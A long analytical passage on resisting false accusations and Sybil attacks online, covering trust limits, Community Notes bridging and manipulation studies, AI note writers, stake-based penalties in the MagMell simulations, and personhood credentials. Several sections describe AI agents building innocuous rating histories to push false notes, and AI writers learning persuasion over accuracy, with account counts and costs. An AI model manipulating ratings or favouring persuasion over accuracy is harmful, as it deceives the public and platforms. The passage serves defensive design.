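With chains of up to six links, an attacker who has paid honest sellers $100 can destroy at most $500 of trust, however many accounts it uses. In a test on a network built from Ethereum payments, with chains of up to eight links, five simulated attackers destroyed an average of 3.6 times what they had paid. The theoretical maximum was seven times.

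Refunds weaken this protection because the limit counts everything the attacker paid, even money it later gets back. If a seller refunds unhappy customers, the attacker may recover its money and keep the trust that the purchase created. If the marketplace cancelled the trust or the complaint whenever it recorded a refund, a fraudulent seller could erase its complaints by refunding only the victims who complain and keeping everyone else's money.

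When Eva honestly reports Carl, she also loses some of her trust link to Ben, whose only mistake was to trust Carl. If she notices the fraud after the deadline, the system has already released the reserved trust, and Carl can use it to cheat someone else. Zhang and colleagues suggest different deadlines for different services, since a longer deadline gives victims more time to report fraud but keeps trust on hold for longer. An attacker can exploit that delay without accusing anyone, by reserving trust again each time the deadline passes so that honest buyers cannot use it.

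## Requiring agreement between opposed groups: Community Notes

Payment records and trust links help a platform judge who is making an accusation, but X, formerly Twitter, judges one kind of accusation by who agrees with it. Volunteers on X can propose a Community Note, a short public correction to a misleading post. X shows the note to everyone only if volunteers who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, a requirement known as bridging.

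A Community Note on X works like an accusation because it tells the public that somebody's post is misleading. A one-star review counts as soon as it appears, but only volunteers see a note until raters from opposed groups agree that it is helpful. A note that too few people rate stays hidden, whereas a defamation complaint about a review in Germany usually succeeds if the reviewer doesn't answer.

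### How the algorithm scores a note

Volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). They do not state their politics. The algorithm infers each person's viewpoint from their past ratings, using a model that Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, write as

predicted rating = μ + *i*(*u*) + *i*(*n*) + *f*(*u*) × *f*(*n*).

Here μ is the overall mean, *i*(*u*) is the generosity of rater *u*, and *i*(*n*) is the note's own term. The last part multiplies the rater's viewpoint factor by the note's, so the model predicts that raters will like notes whose factor has the same sign as theirs. Every hour, X's software finds the values that best fit the ratings. The ratings cover about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). To appear, a note must have an *i*(*n*) of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint factor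 between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass several other checks.

For example, suppose six people rate a note. Ana, Ben and Cleo have a viewpoint factor of −0.5, and Dan, Eva and Finn have +0.5. The overall mean is 0.17, and all six raters are of average generosity, which adds another 0.17. Without any information about the note itself, the model therefore predicts a rating of 0.34. A "helpful" rating, scored as 1, is 0.66 above that prediction, and a "not helpful" rating, scored as 0, is 0.34 below it.

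If the raters' own numbers stay fixed, scoring the note means fitting a straight line to six points. Each point shows a rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and the difference between their actual and predicted ratings on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the note's viewpoint factor. The line's height at the middle of the horizontal axis, where someone in neither camp would be, is the note term.

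Suppose Ana's camp finds a note helpful and Dan's camp does not. The line falls from 0.66 to −0.34, which gives a viewpoint factor of −1 and a note term of 0.16, so the note fails. If only Dan had disliked the note, his camp's average would have been 0.33. The viewpoint factor would then be −0.33 and the note term 0.49, so the note would pass.

If 1,000 more people from Ana's camp rate the rejected note as helpful, the line does not move, because it already passes through 0.66 on their side. The note now has 1,003 votes in favour and three against, but its term is still 0.16. In this simple version, each camp counts once, however many people vote.

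The real algorithm also pulls both of the note's numbers towards zero, with a penalty five times as heavy on the note term as on the viewpoint factor. When either could explain a set of votes, the algorithm therefore mostly adjusts the viewpoint factor. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty affects the note term like nine extra ratings of zero. With the penalties included, the same six raters and some larger groups give these results:

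| Votes | Note term | Viewpoint factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 helpful from one camp, 3 not helpful from the other | 0.06 | −0.46 |
| The same, plus 1,000 helpful from the first camp | 0.24 | −0.84 |
| 1,000 helpful from one camp, none from the other | 0.29 | −0.73 |
| 3 helpful from each camp | 0.26 | 0 |
| 7 helpful from each camp | 0.40 | 0 |

The 1,000 extra votes from one camp move the viewpoint factor by 0.39 but the note term by only 0.17, which is not enough to achieve what 14 votes split evenly between the camps can.

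This protection is weaker against a group near the centre. A thousand people with a viewpoint factor of −0.2 could raise the note term to 0.55 by themselves, because a factor that close to zero counts as only slightly partisan. X's separate requirement of at least four helpful ratings from each side would stop them.

Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise the note term. Suppose ten people at −0.5 like a note, and someone at −1 dislikes it. The new vote pulls down the left end of the line, which makes the line less steep and raises its height in the middle slightly, from 0.21 to 0.22.

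### What the published notes achieve

X published 91,670 (10.7%) of the 857,256 notes proposed between November 2025 and August 2026. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a somewhat lower rate of 8.3% for the four years to January 2025. Notes in that earlier period took an average of 26 hours to appear. In the newer data, a tenth of the notes that Laprevotte used to compare speeds still took more than 35 hours.

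Published notes seem to be accurate and to reduce sharing of the posts they appear on. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites three findings. Allen and others judged 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Slaughter and others found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and Chuai and others found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average.

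The delay removes much of this benefit. Laprevotte cites evidence that roughly 80% of a post's engagement happens before its note appears. If the note then cuts the remaining 20% by 46%, it prevents only about 9% of the post's total engagement.

In 2025, Meta replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with its own notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which it bases on X's algorithm. It published about 6% of proposed notes, according to a September 2025 update cited in the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, adds that a note does not reduce a post's distribution, whereas a fact-checker's label could.

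Many false posts never get a note. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found notes on just 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (eNCA, 2026) reports a study in which X's notes missed the vast majority of false election claims during the 2026 US midterm campaign. Meta's notes did reach politicians' posts in that election, but some were not really fact checks, according to *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

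Bridging therefore seems to stop most false accusations, but also most true ones. That may be acceptable for a label on a public post, since readers can still find the correction elsewhere, but it would be much worse for fraud warnings.

### AI programs that write notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI programs write notes while only people rate them. X adopted this approach in September 2025, and a year later it was publishing 86% more notes a day.

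Miller and colleagues report that X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones in June 2026. They work for X, but *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) also says that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature X added in February 2026, in which its chatbot Grok drafts a note and volunteers improve it with ratings and suggestions.

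Volunteers have limited time to rate notes, so X restricts what AI writers can submit to them. A new writer must first pass automatic tests on its latest 50 notes. For example, at least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must not be abusive. After that, the writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that volunteers found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Of 65 accounts that started the tests, 32 went on to submit notes for rating.

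This is a good model for any queue that accepts accusations from AI agents. An agent that floods the queue with bad accusations soon loses most of its allowance, and moderators don't need to work out whether an AI wrote a particular one. But this only works if the operator cannot easily open new accounts. X requires each AI writer to have a verified email address and phone number.

X's writer also withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Partly for this reason, its notes received just 22% of all ratings in June 2026, even though they made up more than half of the notes published.

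*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), an independent test, found that 13% of AI-written notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of human-written notes. AI notes were also less likely to end up with unhelpful status, at 1.1% compared with 4.1%. The AI notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, so these differences are weak evidence about their quality.

X trains one of its models on what volunteers previously found helpful. This could teach it to write persuasive notes as well as accurate ones, and the volunteers are the main check against notes that are persuasive but inaccurate. The Oversight Board also worries that malicious operators could train AI writers to subtly favour a narrative while appearing neutral. Meta does not let AI programs submit notes, but people may use AI to write their own.

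### How a minority can hide true notes

Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings, because nobody knows which real notes deserve to appear. Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm generally left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. In a smaller test where everybody rated every note, it missed only 1.3%, which suggests that much of the problem comes from having too few ratings.

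The researchers then added bad raters, who behaved normally except when they saw a helpful note they wanted to hide. When about 20% of raters targeted helpful notes from one side, none of those notes appeared, while notes from the other side were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, bad raters could hide at least 90% of the targeted notes with as few as 5% of all raters.

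X tries to exclude bad raters by dropping those who agree with the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. When the bad raters acted independently against all helpful notes, this filter worked until they made up about 12% of all raters. Beyond that, they changed the outcomes, so the filter no longer excluded them. X's data from June 2025 included 1.15 million raters, 12% of which would be 138,000 accounts. An attacker whose accounts rated more often than average would presumably need fewer.

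Hiding a single note takes far fewer accounts. Laprevotte simulated attacks on 10,000 published notes and 10,000 pending ones. The simulation used a reconstruction of the core algorithm without most of X's other safeguards, and the attacker's accounts already had a rating history.

| Accounts used, at most | Pending notes pushed to publication | Published notes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
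| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

With five accounts, an attacker was about 17 times as likely to succeed in hiding a published note as in publishing a pending one. These odds protect people from false accusations, but they also help anyone who wants to hide a true one. The real odds are probably less extreme, because X sometimes keeps a note up until its score falls somewhat below the original threshold, and it locks each note's status two weeks after the note is written.

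Laprevotte proposes publishing a note as soon as its support is at least as strong as that of five notes X has already published. The comparison covers support, opposition and the number of raters in each camp, and the note must still qualify after one more strongly hostile rating. Adding this rule to X's existing ones would have published 39% more notes and cut the share of notes that one account could hide from 24.4% to 5.6%. But it would also have made bad notes easier to publish, since five accounts could have pushed through 17.7% of pending notes instead of 4.0%.

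### Patient agents in both camps

To publish a false note, an attacker needs accounts that the algorithm places in opposite camps. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work for X, tested whether an attacker could create them. They simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes according to an assigned viewpoint. The algorithm gave these accounts viewpoint factors from −0.4 to 0.4, a narrower range than real users' −1 to 1.

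An AI agent could do this without looking unusual, since 100 ratings over six months is about one every two days. The agent doesn't have to befriend anyone, as it would in a trust network, and its ratings can be sensible until the attack.

Accounts in the narrower range could push 7.0% of notes with below-median scores past the 0.40 threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. Accounts spread from −1 to 1 could do this to 10.7%. Neither group could do it to notes that volunteers had clearly rejected. Selvam and colleagues estimate that attacking one note costs $30.50, including $30 for ten phone plans for a month. That is less than the $100 one seller charged for 20 false Google reviews, so bridging alone does not make an attack expensive.

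X and Meta both require accounts to be at least six months old, but agents can wait that long. X also requires a phone number from a trusted carrier, while Meta accepts two-factor authentication instead, which may cost an attacker nothing. Meta admits applicants gradually and at random, so an attacker who needs ten accounts in the programme has to prepare many more.

The two-thirds filter adds little protection against patient agents. An account that rates 100 notes sensibly and lies about ten can agree with the outcome around 90% of the time, enough to pass the filter. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes giving better raters more influence, but agents could earn that influence too, just as they could earn a good record in a report queue.

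X's checks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes are more useful. If an attacker could reuse ten accounts indefinitely, each additional false note would cost only the 50 cents of labour for ten ratings, and AI agents would lower that cost further. The checks force the attacker to replace accounts or mix them in new combinations.

The most promising defence is to stop attackers from choosing what they rate. X now asks randomly selected volunteers to rate notes and calculates a separate score from their answers. If that score differs too much from the overall one, X does not publish the note. If X asks 1% of raters about each note, an attacker who wants ten accounts in that sample needs about 1,000 in the programme, which raises the estimated cost from $30.50 to about $3,000. This defence doesn't depend on recognising AI agents, and volunteers can still rate any note.

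Selvam and colleagues did not measure how often an attack would succeed against all of X's safeguards together. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had detected no coordinated manipulation of its notes, but it could have missed some. People do try to manipulate notes. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to its investigation of a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes.

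### Where bridging does not fit

Most accusations against a small shop or a private person would never attract enough raters. Under X's penalties, a complaint would need unanimous support from 14 raters of average generosity to be published. A complaint supported by three cheated customers would get a note term of only 0.17, which is too low for publication. Without the penalties, two people from opposite camps could publish a complaint, but an attacker could also publish one with two accounts.

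Even on X, many notes stop receiving ratings before they have enough. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, 34% of the pending notes that failed only because of their score had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day. A complaint about a local plumber would presumably attract far less interest than a viral post.

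The people who did rate such a complaint would also have little evidence to judge it by. A Community Note usually links to a source that anyone can check. If a woman says a plumber took her deposit and never came back, neither conservatives nor liberals can tell from her complaint whether it is true. Their agreement would show only that they found it convincing, and AI agents can write convincing complaints.

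Bridging also works only if the camps are divided over something relevant to the accusation. The algorithm finds whatever division best explains past ratings. An expert told the Oversight Board that this might be a taste for memes or support for a particular football star. If restaurant reviewers are divided by whether they like spicy food, agreement between the two camps is no reason to believe that a restaurant gave somebody food poisoning.

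A more serious problem arises when the opposed camps share a prejudice. If both dislike a religious minority, a false accusation against one of its members may win support from both, and the algorithm would treat their agreement as strong evidence. The Board warns of this danger and cites a group of South Asian organisations that presented some evidence of it in India. Modelling more dimensions of disagreement could help, but only if enough members of the minority take part for the algorithm to detect their viewpoint.

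Bridging is best suited to accusations about public claims that many people have seen and can check for themselves. For other accusations, it can at most supplement other evidence. In MagMell, Prost's proposed system for scientific publishing, bridging supplies one of five families of signals.

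## Making accusers risk their own standing: the MagMell simulations

Making an accusation used to require at least the time it took to write. A platform can restore some deterrent by requiring accusers to stake standing or money, which they lose if the accusation turns out to be false. This works the same way whether a person or an AI agent wrote the accusation, but someone eventually has to find out whether it was true.

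### Charges for downvoting and checks on moderators

On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, anyone who votes down an answer loses one point of their own reputation. Nobody checks the vote afterwards, so the voter loses the point whether the answer was useless or excellent, rather than risking it on being right. The rule therefore discourages honest and dishonest downvotes equally, and an attacker who needs only ten downvotes can easily accept the loss of ten points.

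Users also need 125 points before they can vote down, which probably does more to keep out Sybil identities. Stack Overflow (2025) reports that tens of thousands of people a month try to vote up or down without enough points. In July 2025 it announced an experiment that gives some of them five votes a week, although downvoting an answer still takes a point from the voter.

Slashdot, a technology news site, comes closer to a real stake. It gives users with good records five moderation points at a time, and each point moves a comment's score up or down by one. Other users then mark a random selection of these decisions as fair or unfair. Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation* explains that anyone can mark decisions except the newest 7.5% of accounts. The marks can change a moderator's "karma", the site's measure of standing, and bad moderators can lose the ability to moderate.

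Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analysed two months of data from 2003, with about 294,000 moderation decisions and 1.6 million checks on them. The checkers agreed with 94% of the decisions to raise a score, but with only 77% of the decisions to lower one. When at least two-thirds of the checkers thought a negative decision unfair, another moderator reversed it only 40% of the time, so punishing an unfair accuser doesn't by itself repair the damage to the target.

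Slashdot also needed more than five checks for every decision. It could manage this because it rationed moderation points, so no ordinary user made more than 164 decisions in the two months.

### Influence that raters have to earn

Resnick and Sami designed the influence limiter in 2007 for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict how much a user will like something. A rater gains influence only by having been right. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), explain how it works. Each time someone rates an item, the system records how much the rating changed its prediction for a given user. If that user later rates the item too, the system can see whether the change made the prediction better or worse. It then limits the rater's influence on the next item so that

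possible harm ≤ net help so far + *c* / *n*,

where *n* is the number of Sybil identities the site wants to withstand and *c* is the total harm it will tolerate from them.

Suppose a site sets *n* to 1,000 and *c* to 10 points of prediction error. Each new account can add at most 0.01 points of error. An account whose ratings have removed 2 points of error could add 2.01 with one lie, but would have no influence left afterwards. The thousand accounts' net harm cannot exceed 10 points, however they behave.

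This guarantee protects readers as a group better than it protects the person accused. An attacker could rate a hundred restaurants accurately, then use all the credit this earned on a false accusation against one more. That would harm the restaurant's owner even though readers would be no worse off overall. The limiter also counts only a rating's immediate effect and learns from it only if the user eventually rates the item. A warning about a shop keeps people away, so few of them find out whether it was justified.

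This protection also affects honest newcomers, because the system ignores part of the information in their ratings until they have proved themselves. The most information it can lose from each honest rater grows in proportion to log(*n* / *c*). In the example, preparing for a million Sybil identities instead of a thousand would multiply that maximum by 2.5. Resnick and Sami also proved that any system with the same guarantee must lose information at about this rate in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from a lucky guesser. A system that had to withstand an unlimited number of Sybil identities would have to ignore honest raters completely. Past accuracy can therefore serve as a stake only if something else limits how many accounts an attacker can get.

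### Entry and stakes in MagMell

MagMell, which Prost proposed in November 2026, combines stakes with such a limit. Researchers would publish papers on it without prior review, and other researchers would judge the papers afterwards. Nobody has built MagMell, so all the results below come from simulations with invented researchers, papers and attackers.

To earn a reputation, a newcomer normally needs an existing member or an institution to vouch for them. A member who vouches stakes part of their own reputation for a year and loses it if the newcomer turns out to be a Sybil identity or part of a collusion ring. Each member can vouch for five people a year. For the first 26 weeks, newcomers can make only small stakes and cannot vouch for anyone. After that, a fake member with enough reputation to stake could vouch for more fakes, so the size of the stake required to vouch matters a lot, and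 Prost has not yet set it. MagMell charges no entry fee, because a fee would exclude researchers with little money.

Anyone who praises or criticises a paper also stakes reputation on that judgement, up to a tenth of what they have available. MagMell records a forecast of how well the paper will do, on a scale from −1 to 1. One or two years later, it checks how often independent readers cited or used the paper, given how many of them had read it. If the outcome differs from the forecast by *d* in the direction the reviewer predicted, the reviewer gets back

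stake × (1 + 0.3 × *d*).

If the outcome differs by *d* in the other direction, the reviewer loses 0.3 × *d* of the stake for mistaken praise and 0.45 × *d* for mistaken criticism. For example, if a critic stakes 100 points on a paper with a forecast of 0.2 and the outcome is −0.6, the critic gets back 124 points. If the outcome is 0.7, the critic gets back 77.5, whereas a reviewer whose praise was wrong by the same margin would get back 85. A smaller adjustment for how informative the judgement was can change these amounts. MagMell destroys the lost points rather than redistributing them, so nobody profits from another person's mistake.

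### Why MagMell uses the lowest signal

MagMell ranks authors by several signals, including how much recognition their papers receive, how trustworthy the people citing them are, and how often they return the favour. An attacker can usually raise one of these at the expense of another. Suppose an author scores 50 on recognition and 50 on the trustworthiness of their citers, and then adds citations from Sybil identities:

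| | Recognition | Trust in citers | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After | 90 | 20 | 55 | 20 |

The attacker benefits if the site ranks authors by the average, but loses 30 points if it ranks them by the minimum. Prost compares ranking by the minimum to treating HIV with several drugs at once, because the other drugs still suppress a virus that resists one of them.

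Using the minimum of the two scores protects less well when an author's honest scores are uneven. An author with 50 for recognition and 80 for trust could add about 43% as many fake citations as real ones, which would bring both scores to 67 and raise the minimum by 17.

Prost proved a general limit for a simplified model in which each trick always has the same effect and the same cost. If some mix of tricks raises every signal by more than the mix costs, an attacker's gain can grow without limit. If no such mix exists, then under the minimum

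gain from gaming ≤ highest honest signal − lowest honest signal.

An author whose signals are all equal therefore gains nothing by cheating. The author with unequal signals could gain at most 30, and gained 17.

A weighted average can also make cheating unprofitable, but only with the right weights. In this example, trust in citers would need at least four-sevenths of the weight. A designer would have to know how every trick affects every signal to choose those weights, but not to use the minimum. No formula helps against a trick that easily raises every signal, and Prost does not claim that MagMell's signals rule out such tricks. In a more realistic model, the proof covers only small amounts of cheating.

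### Results for Sybil identities, rings and floods

Prost simulated three attacks in populations of 3,000 invented researchers. In the first, Sybil identities cited the attacker. In the second, members of a collusion ring, who had ordinary levels of trust, traded citations with the attacker. In the third, the attacker published a flood of AI-generated papers that averaged 0.1 citations each. The table shows how many percentage points a newcomer with one strong paper rose or fell in the ranking. Low scores pull down a geometric mean more than they pull down an ordinary average.

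| Attack | Minimum | Average | Geometric mean | Recognition only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 generated papers | +3.1 | −10.4 | −21.9 | +3.0 |
| 50 generated papers | −61.4 | −2.3 | −33.1 | +18.2 |
| 400 citations from Sybil identities | −61.8 | +42.0 | −16.0 | +39.0 |
| 400 citations from a ring | −61.8 | −10.7 | −42.9 | +39.4 |

Under the minimum, all three attacks backfired once they were large enough. A small flood still helped the attacker slightly, because MagMell has to tolerate honest authors who have written a few uncited papers.

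In another simulation, a larger ring of colluders made up 5% of all authors. Without any checks, they ranked 45 points above honest authors of the same quality. The checks were designed to flag only the most suspicious 2% of accounts, which was a mistake. They missed most of the ring and only reduced its lead to 34 points. After Prost added a fixed limit on how many citations an author could return, the ring ranked 27 points below comparable honest authors.

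The minimum also ranks honest researchers less accurately than the average does. The correlation between their rank and their true quality, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.51 under the minimum and 0.62 under the average. When citations were a weak indicator of quality, the correlations fell to 0.31 and 0.49. About 5% of honest accounts lost at least ten points in the ranking because of a failed check, which would send them to a human examiner. Researchers with unusual but legitimate habits, such as fast reading, were 2.7 times as likely as typical ones to be sent to an examiner.

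The geometric mean ranked honest authors more accurately than the minimum, at 0.57, and made every attack in these tests unprofitable, so Prost doesn't conclude that the minimum is better. The attackers followed fixed plans and never combined tricks, so a clever attacker might do better against either formula. All three attacks were forms of self-promotion, and Prost did not simulate a campaign of false criticism against a competitor.

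### Why criticism is rarely settled

Honest criticism did appear in a simulation of 1,500 authors over four years, including a two-year warm-up. In the simulation, MagMell settled stakes after 26 weeks, sooner than it would in practice. It returned a stake without gain or loss if fewer than ten independent readers had opened the paper or if the outcome was unclear.

This happened to 98% of honest criticisms, compared with 51% of honest praise. By settlement, criticised papers had an average of 1.4 independent reads, while praised papers had 79. Honest critics earned nothing on average for being right.

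Most criticisms went unsettled because few people were reading the criticized papers, which the system had already ranked low. Even when Prost removed the effect of criticism on a paper's visibility, 97% of criticisms went unsettled. A longer wait would probably help only a little, since even four times as many reads would leave the average below ten.

Prost tried two remedies. The first counted every reader without a direct link to the critic, instead of only readers from other research communities. It reduced the share of criticisms left unsettled to 84%, but also made praising papers at random profitable, for reasons Prost could not identify. The second required everyone to devote 15% of their reading to criticised papers. It reduced the unsettled share to 81%, but the correlation between rank and quality fell from 0.85 to 0.73 (correlations were higher throughout in this simulation),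 and the chance that a new paper of average quality got noticed fell from 51% to 30%. Prost adopted neither remedy and calls settling criticism the design's main open problem. One untested idea is to have a randomly chosen panel examine the paper whenever somebody stakes enough on a criticism.

Other platforms may have better evidence. A parcel company's records can settle a complaint about a missing delivery without waiting for more customers to order from the same shop. But many accusations concern acts that leave even less evidence than a bad paper does, such as a manager making threats in private.

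### How large a stake must be

Suppose a false accuser gains *G* from an accusation and loses *S* if someone exposes it, which happens with probability *q*. On average, the accuser loses *q* × *S*, so the stake deters the accusation only if

*q* × *S* > *G*.

If sinking a competitor's rating is worth $100 and half of all false accusations are exposed, the penalty has to exceed $200 to deter an attacker, or $5,000 if only 2% are exposed. An attacker also can't lose more than the account has at stake. If the only stake is the $5 the account cost, and the chance of exposure is one half, the penalty won't deter anyone who stands to gain more than $2.50.

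A large penalty also frightens honest people, because moderators will sometimes judge a true accusation to be false. If this happens with probability *e*, and warning others is worth *B* to an honest accuser, that person will speak up only if *e* × *S* is less than *B*. A penalty that stops liars without stopping honest accusers therefore has to satisfy

*G* / *q* < *S* < *B* / *e*.

Suppose lying is worth $100, an honest warning is worth $10 to the person who gives it, and moderators wrongly reject 5% of true accusations. Honest people stop speaking up when the penalty for a rejected accusation reaches $200. If moderators expose 60% of false accusations, any penalty between $167 and $200 deters liars without silencing honest people. If they expose only 40%, no penalty does both, because it would take more than $250 to deter the liars.

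MagMell's penalties are small by this measure. A critic can stake at most 10% of their available reputation and lose at most 55% of that stake (45% for being wrong and 10% for an uninformative judgement), or 5.5% of their available reputation. If only 2% of false criticisms were settled, as with honest ones, the average loss would be at most 0.11%. The share settled could be higher for attacks on good papers, because many people read those papers. If half were settled, the average loss could reach nearly 3%. An honest but little-known author would have less protection, since a false criticism of their work might never be settled.

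### Who stays silent

Prost also calculated how different reviewers would respond to these incentives. The reviewers had uncertain evidence about each paper and could praise it, criticise it or keep quiet. When locking up a stake cost nothing and the penalties for mistaken praise and mistaken criticism were equal, reviewers who were indifferent to risk criticised 87% of clearly overrated papers. When the lock-up cost 5% of the stake, they criticised 42%, or 39% with the higher penalty for mistaken criticism. Reviewers who strongly disliked risk criticised only 15%. At least 93% of the remaining criticisms were right, up from 75%. But most overrated papers escaped criticism, even though the calculation assumed that 80% of judgements would be settled.

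Stakes also favour people who can afford to lose them. A $200 penalty hardly matters to a hotel chain, but a tenant who has lost a deposit may not have $200 to risk. In MagMell, members stake a share of their reputation instead, which is fairer but would not deter a Sybil identity that has almost none. MagMell therefore sets a minimum stake for criticism, which again excludes some honest members. To help them, Prost suggests allowing members in the lower half of the ranking two criticisms a year with limited losses. An attacker with 1,000 Sybil identities in that half could then make 2,000 accusations a year, also with limited losses.

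Newcomers have no standing to risk, and someone who joins a site only to report a fraud can't wait through 26 weeks of probation.

Whistleblowers have the most to fear from a mistaken ruling. A nurse who reports a hospital may be right but unable to prove it, because the hospital holds the records. Moderators are then likely to reject her accusation even though it is true, so even a modest penalty could silence her. She may also lose her job if her name comes out. MagMell is meant to let critics use pseudonyms while still gaining or losing reputation, but nobody has yet worked out the cryptography. Its design also publishes who has read which paper and when, which could reveal who wrote an anonymous criticism of a paper few people have read.

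A newspaper or a union could examine a whistleblower's evidence and stake its own standing on it. Slashdot instead allowed anonymous comments without any stake, but started their scores at 0 rather than the usual 1, which hid them from most readers until a moderator raised the score. In the data that Lampe and Resnick studied, about 2% of comments that started at 0 reached a score of 4 or 5, compared with about 7% of those that started at 1. Differences in quality may explain some of that gap, but under this system an anonymous warning also depends on a moderator noticing it.

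### When influence is for sale

If a site let newcomers buy the standing they lack, attackers could buy it too. Steemit, a blockchain-based social network, rewards posts and votes with a cryptocurrency, and users who hold more of it have more voting power. Li and Palanisamy (2019), in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, found that bots bought voting power from large holders and sold it to users who wanted to promote their posts.

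Bots also downvoted posts, though perhaps less than Prost suggests in calling Steemit's downvoting largely their work. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Downvoting in Blockchain-based Online Social Media Platforms*, studied votes from 2016 to 2020. Suspected bots made up about 14% of the users who cast more than 100 downvotes, but only 2.6% of all downvoters. The researchers identified bots by usernames such as "cheetah01", so they may have missed some bots and counted some people as bots. About 9% of downvotes were between users who had downvoted each other, which may indicate retaliation. The researchers concluded that a small number of users may have abused downvoting, but not on a large scale.

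A change to Steemit's rules offers some evidence of what happens when accusers give up less to make an accusation. Users originally had one limited supply of voting power, so every downvote used up power that could have earned them money as an upvote. In August 2019 Steemit gave everyone a separate supply for downvotes, hoping that they would use it against vote manipulation. *Impact of downvotes on bot and user engagement* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found that upvotes by bots fell after the change, as intended. But users also downvoted each other in return more often, and the number of posts and comments fell. The study compared behaviour before and after a single date, so something else may have contributed to these changes.

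Purchased influence eventually decided who controlled the platform. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the entrepreneur Justin Sun persuaded several cryptocurrency exchanges to vote with the millions of Steem tokens they held, which let him change the platform's rules. Many longtime users left for another blockchain.

MagMell is designed to prevent this by making reputation impossible to transfer, but an owner can still sell a whole account by handing over its cryptographic key. Prost expects that buying an established account would give the buyer higher values than a new account on four of MagMell's ten signals and would lower only one, which measures how consistently the account has behaved over time. If the buyer imitated the previous owner for a few months, that signal might not fall either.

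## Proving that an accuser is a real person or a real customer

Attackers would find it harder to buy accounts if each person could have only one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes enforcing such a limit with a digital proof that an account belongs to one real person, without revealing which person. A site that required this credential could limit how many accusations each person makes and keep out anyone it had banned. The credential wouldn't show whether an accuser had anything to complain about, so the site would also need other evidence, such as proof of a purchase, a booking or a visit.

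### How a personhood credential works

Suppose Maria wants to report a fraudulent shop on a review site that requires a credential. Adler and colleagues leave the exact method open, but one version they sketch has four steps:

1. Maria applies to an issuer, such as a government, a charity or a company. The issuer checks that she is a real person and has not already received a credential from it. It might examine her passport, scan her irises or ask existing members to vouch for her.
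2. Her phone creates a pair of keys, which are long numbers. The private key stays secret, and the issuer adds the public key to a list. The issuer can mark her passport number as used without recording which public key is hers.
3. When Maria joins the review site, her phone proves that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that convinces the site of this and reveals nothing else, including which key is hers.
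4. The phone also combines her credential with the site's name to compute another number, called a nullifier. Maria gets the same nullifier every time she uses this site, so it serves as her fixed pseudonym there. Other sites get different numbers and cannot link them to one another.

If the site bans Maria, she can come back with a new e-mail address and phone number, but her credential will still produce the banned nullifier. A site could also use this method to limit each person to, say, three accounts.

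Friedman and Resnick's 2001 proposal for once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, or "free but unreplaceable pseudonyms", was a forerunner of this design. In their scheme, people could still use ordinary names, but everyone would treat those who did as untrustworthy. Adler and colleagues expect something similar for people who don't use a credential, because others may discount what they post. A credential that is voluntary in theory could therefore become necessary for anyone who wants others to believe their complaint.

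Fixed pseudonyms would help honest newcomers. *Unique Pseudonyms*, a blog post about such identifiers, points out that an ordinary pseudonym can only show that its owner has a good record, while a unique one can also show the absence of a bad one. Maria has no record on the review site, but her nullifier shows that the site has never banned her. In *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, Ford and Strauss (2008) blame the lack of accountability online on disposable identities rather than on anonymity.

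A ban may not last, though. To limit theft and lending, Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire or holders to verify themselves again periodically. If Maria received a new credential every year, she would also get a new nullifier, and her ban would lapse. They warn that replacing lost credentials too easily would weaken the limit in the same way. They also want several issuers, so that no single one controls who can take part. But if a site accepts credentials from three issuers, one person can open three accounts, and the site has to catch each one separately.

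An operator could use the same credential to vouch for an AI agent. If GitHub had required one from Rathbun's operator, it could have suspended the operator and blocked any new agent under that credential. It could have done this without learning the operator's name, but Scott Shambaugh would then still not have known whom to sue.

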